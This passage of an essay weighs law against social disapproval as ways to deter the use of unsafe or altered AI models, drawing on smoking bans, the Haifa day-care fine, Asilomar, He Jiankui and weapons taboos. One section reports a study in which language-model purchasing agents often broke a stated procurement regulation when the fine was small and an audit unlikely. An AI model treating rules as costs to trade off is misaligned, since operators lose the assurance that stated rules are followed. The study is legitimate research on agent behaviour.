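Finally, a law gives bystanders the authority to object. *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (Cooter, 2000) reports that pavements in Berkeley, California, became much cleaner after the city required owners to clean up after their dogs, although officials never issued a citation. Cooter thinks that residents became bolder about complaining and that dog owners knew it. Similarly, smoking in American airport terminals almost disappeared once signs prohibited it, apparently without any official enforcement.

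He explains this with a simple model. People give something up when they obey a norm, but obeying becomes more worthwhile as more people do it, because they put more pressure on those who don't. In his illustration, if people expect fewer than 20 percent of others to obey, obedience falls to nothing. If they expect more than 20 percent to, it rises until half the population obeys. A believable announcement can therefore move a town from no obedience to half the population obeying without any fines. *Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) cites experiments that put the tipping point for overturning a norm at about 25 percent. Players in those experiments were only agreeing on a name for something, so they lost very little by switching, less than people would lose by giving up a useful model.

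Cooter warned officials not to announce a plan until it can succeed, and he pointed to France, where smokers often ignored bans. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* later found that before a national ban reached restaurants, 70.8 percent of smokers who went to one had noticed people smoking inside, compared with 2.0 percent eight months after the ban. This shows that a habit of ignoring rules can end quickly, but because the ban carried fines, it doesn't show what a sign can do alone.

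All of these examples involve a bystander who can complain. A person who runs an altered model at home has no bystander for a law to embolden. The law's message may also change before it reaches the user. Nadler (2017) argues that law influences people mainly by shaping the values of the groups they belong to. If so, members of a forum for altered models would judge a ban largely by what other members thought of it.

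A local rule can have little effect on the people subject to it. In *Effect of smoking regulations in local restaurants on smokers' anti-smoking attitudes*, Albers, Siegel and colleagues (2007) interviewed 1,712 smokers in Massachusetts and questioned them again two years later. Some lived in towns that had completely banned smoking in restaurants, and others in towns with weaker rules or none. The bans had no effect on how many people quit. Smokers in towns with a ban were somewhat more likely to consider smoking in bars unacceptable, but only if they had already thought so at the first interview, and the effect was marginal.

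Among smokers who had already tried to quit, the odds of trying again were about three times as high in towns with a ban. For example, if 40 percent of them tried again in towns without a ban, about 67 percent would try again in towns with one. Towns choose their own rules, so stronger local disapproval may have produced both the ban and the attempts. Either way, the study suggests that a law mostly reinforces what people already believe. A ban on altered models might encourage uneasy users to stop but change few enthusiasts' minds.

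### A fine that made parents later

A law can also weaken a norm. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents at least ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later these centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

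| Late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The usual explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now thought they were paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on information. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so before the fine they couldn't know whether the manager would, for example, exclude their child if they came late too often. When she announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do, and cancelling it gave them no reason to expect anything harsher. This would explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested how far they could go, and why it stayed high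 after the fine ended.

Both explanations apply to an employer who wants to discourage unapproved AI tools. If the company deducts $5 from a worker's pay for each use, workers who save an hour by using the tool will gladly pay. Workers who had feared losing a promotion will also learn that they risk only $5.

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, got the opposite result from a fine for the same offence. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups at 32 children's centres there fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced the fine. The town first consulted parents and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could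 happen. The study compares one year with the next, so something else may have contributed to the fall, and it can't show which feature of the penalty mattered most.

This complicates Kahan's advice to start with mild penalties, because a mild penalty may express no condemnation. The Haifa centres added their fine to the monthly bill, where it looked like any other charge. A mild penalty for using an unsafe model would probably need to come with a reprimand and the threat of a harsher penalty.

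### Scientists who policed themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. No law backed the request, but Berg later judged that it had worked. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

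Few laboratories could do these experiments, and many of their leaders knew one another and depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory supplied a widely used plasmid (a small ring of DNA), made recipients promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments or pass it on. The pause lasted only about seven months, and secret work would have brought little reward, since scientists build careers on what they publish.

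From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health required the scientists it funded to follow detailed rules for recombinant DNA research, so violators could lose grants as well as respect. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost federal funding and resigned as head of his division. Law and disapproval reinforced each other by then, but they had not stopped him from doing the experiment abroad.

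He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, broke a similar norm and announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this but set no penalty, and scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called such births irresponsible. Far more laboratories could edit an embryo in 2018 than could recombine DNA in 1974, because the newer tools were cheap and easy to use. Several foreign scientists knew of He's plans but did not make them public. The births became public largely because he wanted recognition and had prepared a publicity campaign.

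Chinese and foreign scientists condemned He Jiankui within days of his announcement in 2018 that gene-edited babies had been born. His university dismissed him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos had failed to prevent the births, but the outrage led China to make such work a specific crime in 2021. Interest in the idea has continued. He attracted an online following after his release, and in 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, raised money for research on embryo editing.

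### Weapons that governments hesitate to use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or in the 1991 war against Iraq, even though neither opponent had them. American leaders also worried about how the world would see them. Only nine countries have these weapons, and nobody could hide a nuclear attack. Nobody has broken the norm against using them since 1945, so we don't know what a violator would lose.

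The taboo against using nuclear weapons is much stronger than the one against having them, and it hasn't kept India, Pakistan or North Korea from building bombs. It may also be weaker than it seems. In a survey published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 percent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Practical reasons, such as the power of conventional weapons, may account for some of the restraint.

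Armies have repeatedly broken the taboo on chemical weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price traces the modern norm partly to an 1899 declaration against gas shells, which governments made before anyone had used such shells on a large scale. Armies used gas anyway in the First World War. A 1925 protocol banned its use again but provided no inspectors or penalties. European armies nevertheless did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, when each side could have retaliated.

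The norm against chemical weapons failed most often when the victims couldn't retaliate. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. Iraq lost little, because Western governments that preferred it to Iran continued to support it. Dozens of governments have had the means to make these weapons, and although victims' injuries usually reveal an attack, a government can deny responsibility. A treaty that took effect in 1997 added inspections. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, Syria joined the treaty and gave up its declared stockpile only after the United States threatened to bomb it, and it later used chemical weapons again.

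People who run downloaded models differ from all these actors in several important ways. There are millions of potential users, and most have never met. They can benefit without publishing anything, so they lack the motive to publish that exposed He. Cohen could ask colleagues not to share his plasmid, but anyone can copy a model's weights without asking a supplier. Baronchelli contrasts AI with nuclear power, which governments run, and notes that people can deploy AI while leaving "virtually no traces".

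The decision to publish a powerful model's weights is much more like the scientific cases, because few companies can make it, they do so openly, and they want credit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes an appeal of September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories, for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI. Any such norm would be fragile if one company could profit by breaking it. Cooter recalls that established American law firms once refused to organise hostile takeovers, but nearly all of them began doing so after one firm broke ranks.

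### AI agents that read about disapproval

Nobody has tested whether a law or a community's disapproval does more to keep people from using unsafe models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents in place of people. In the study, twelve language models each acted as a purchasing assistant and chose one of five suppliers of printer toner. The two suppliers with an environmental certificate charged at least $5,200, while the other three charged about $3,000 and delivered faster.

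Some prompts mentioned a state regulation on purchases from uncertified suppliers. Others mentioned criticism from local community groups, critical press coverage or competitors who had begun to require certificates. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose a certified supplier.

| What the prompt mentioned | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Community criticism | 94% | 82% |
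| Press coverage | 92% | 73% |
| Competitors' practice | 80% | 64% |
| Regulation only | 69% | 45% |
| None of these | 0–8%, depending on the model | Not applicable |

Disapproval appears to work better than law in the first column, but the regulation in that comparison was very mild. The prompt said only that the state had enacted it and that "Legal wanted us to be aware". When the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers, each model complied in 83 to 100 percent of its choices.

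The community message was probably added to the regulation rather than replacing it. Okamoto and colleagues describe the set-up both ways, but the prompts with community criticism could also mention the regulation's fine, which would make no sense without the regulation. The 94 percent is therefore better evidence that disapproval strengthens a vague law than that it can work without one.

The small fine lowered compliance in every row, much as in Haifa. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, always complied when the prompt stated the requirement as a command, but it complied only 34 percent of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. A certified supplier cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest one, so breaking the rule was cheaper even for a company that expected an occasional fine.

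These results may not carry over to people. A language model has no friends or career to lose, so fear of contempt can't explain its choices. It more likely took the message as a clue to what the company wanted, particularly since the message said that leadership had raised the matter at a staff meeting. The agents also had to tell a colleague what they chose, whereas a person can hide a purchase. Twelve models answering the same question 25 times also don't represent well a population that includes people who enjoy defying activists. Someone who runs an altered model at home writes its prompts and is unlikely to mention other people's objections in them.

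### Does regulation need stigma?

Miller claims that regulation without moral stigma usually works poorly. He argues that laws depend on police and soldiers, who won't use force against determined AI developers unless they believe the rules are right. He cites the campaigns against slavery, landmines, and chemical and biological weapons as cases where condemnation and law supported each other.

Kahan's evidence about drunk driving and domestic violence supports his argument, since police and juries avoided enforcing penalties they thought too harsh. But some rules work with very little moral feeling behind them. Drivers obey one-way signs out of self-interest, and the American export controls took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market at once, though hardly anyone thought their users were immoral.

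Miller's own examples also show how much stigma depends on law and force. Slave owners in the American South lived among people who approved of slavery, and it took a war to free the people they held after decades of condemnation from elsewhere had failed to do so. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty against landmines because they feared Russia. People still disapproved of landmines, but these governments now had more to gain from using them.

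Miller's claim is most persuasive for laws against conduct that other people can see and report, such as selling access to a model built for ransomware. Employees and customers who find the business disgraceful are more likely to go to the police, but they can't report private use that they don't see.
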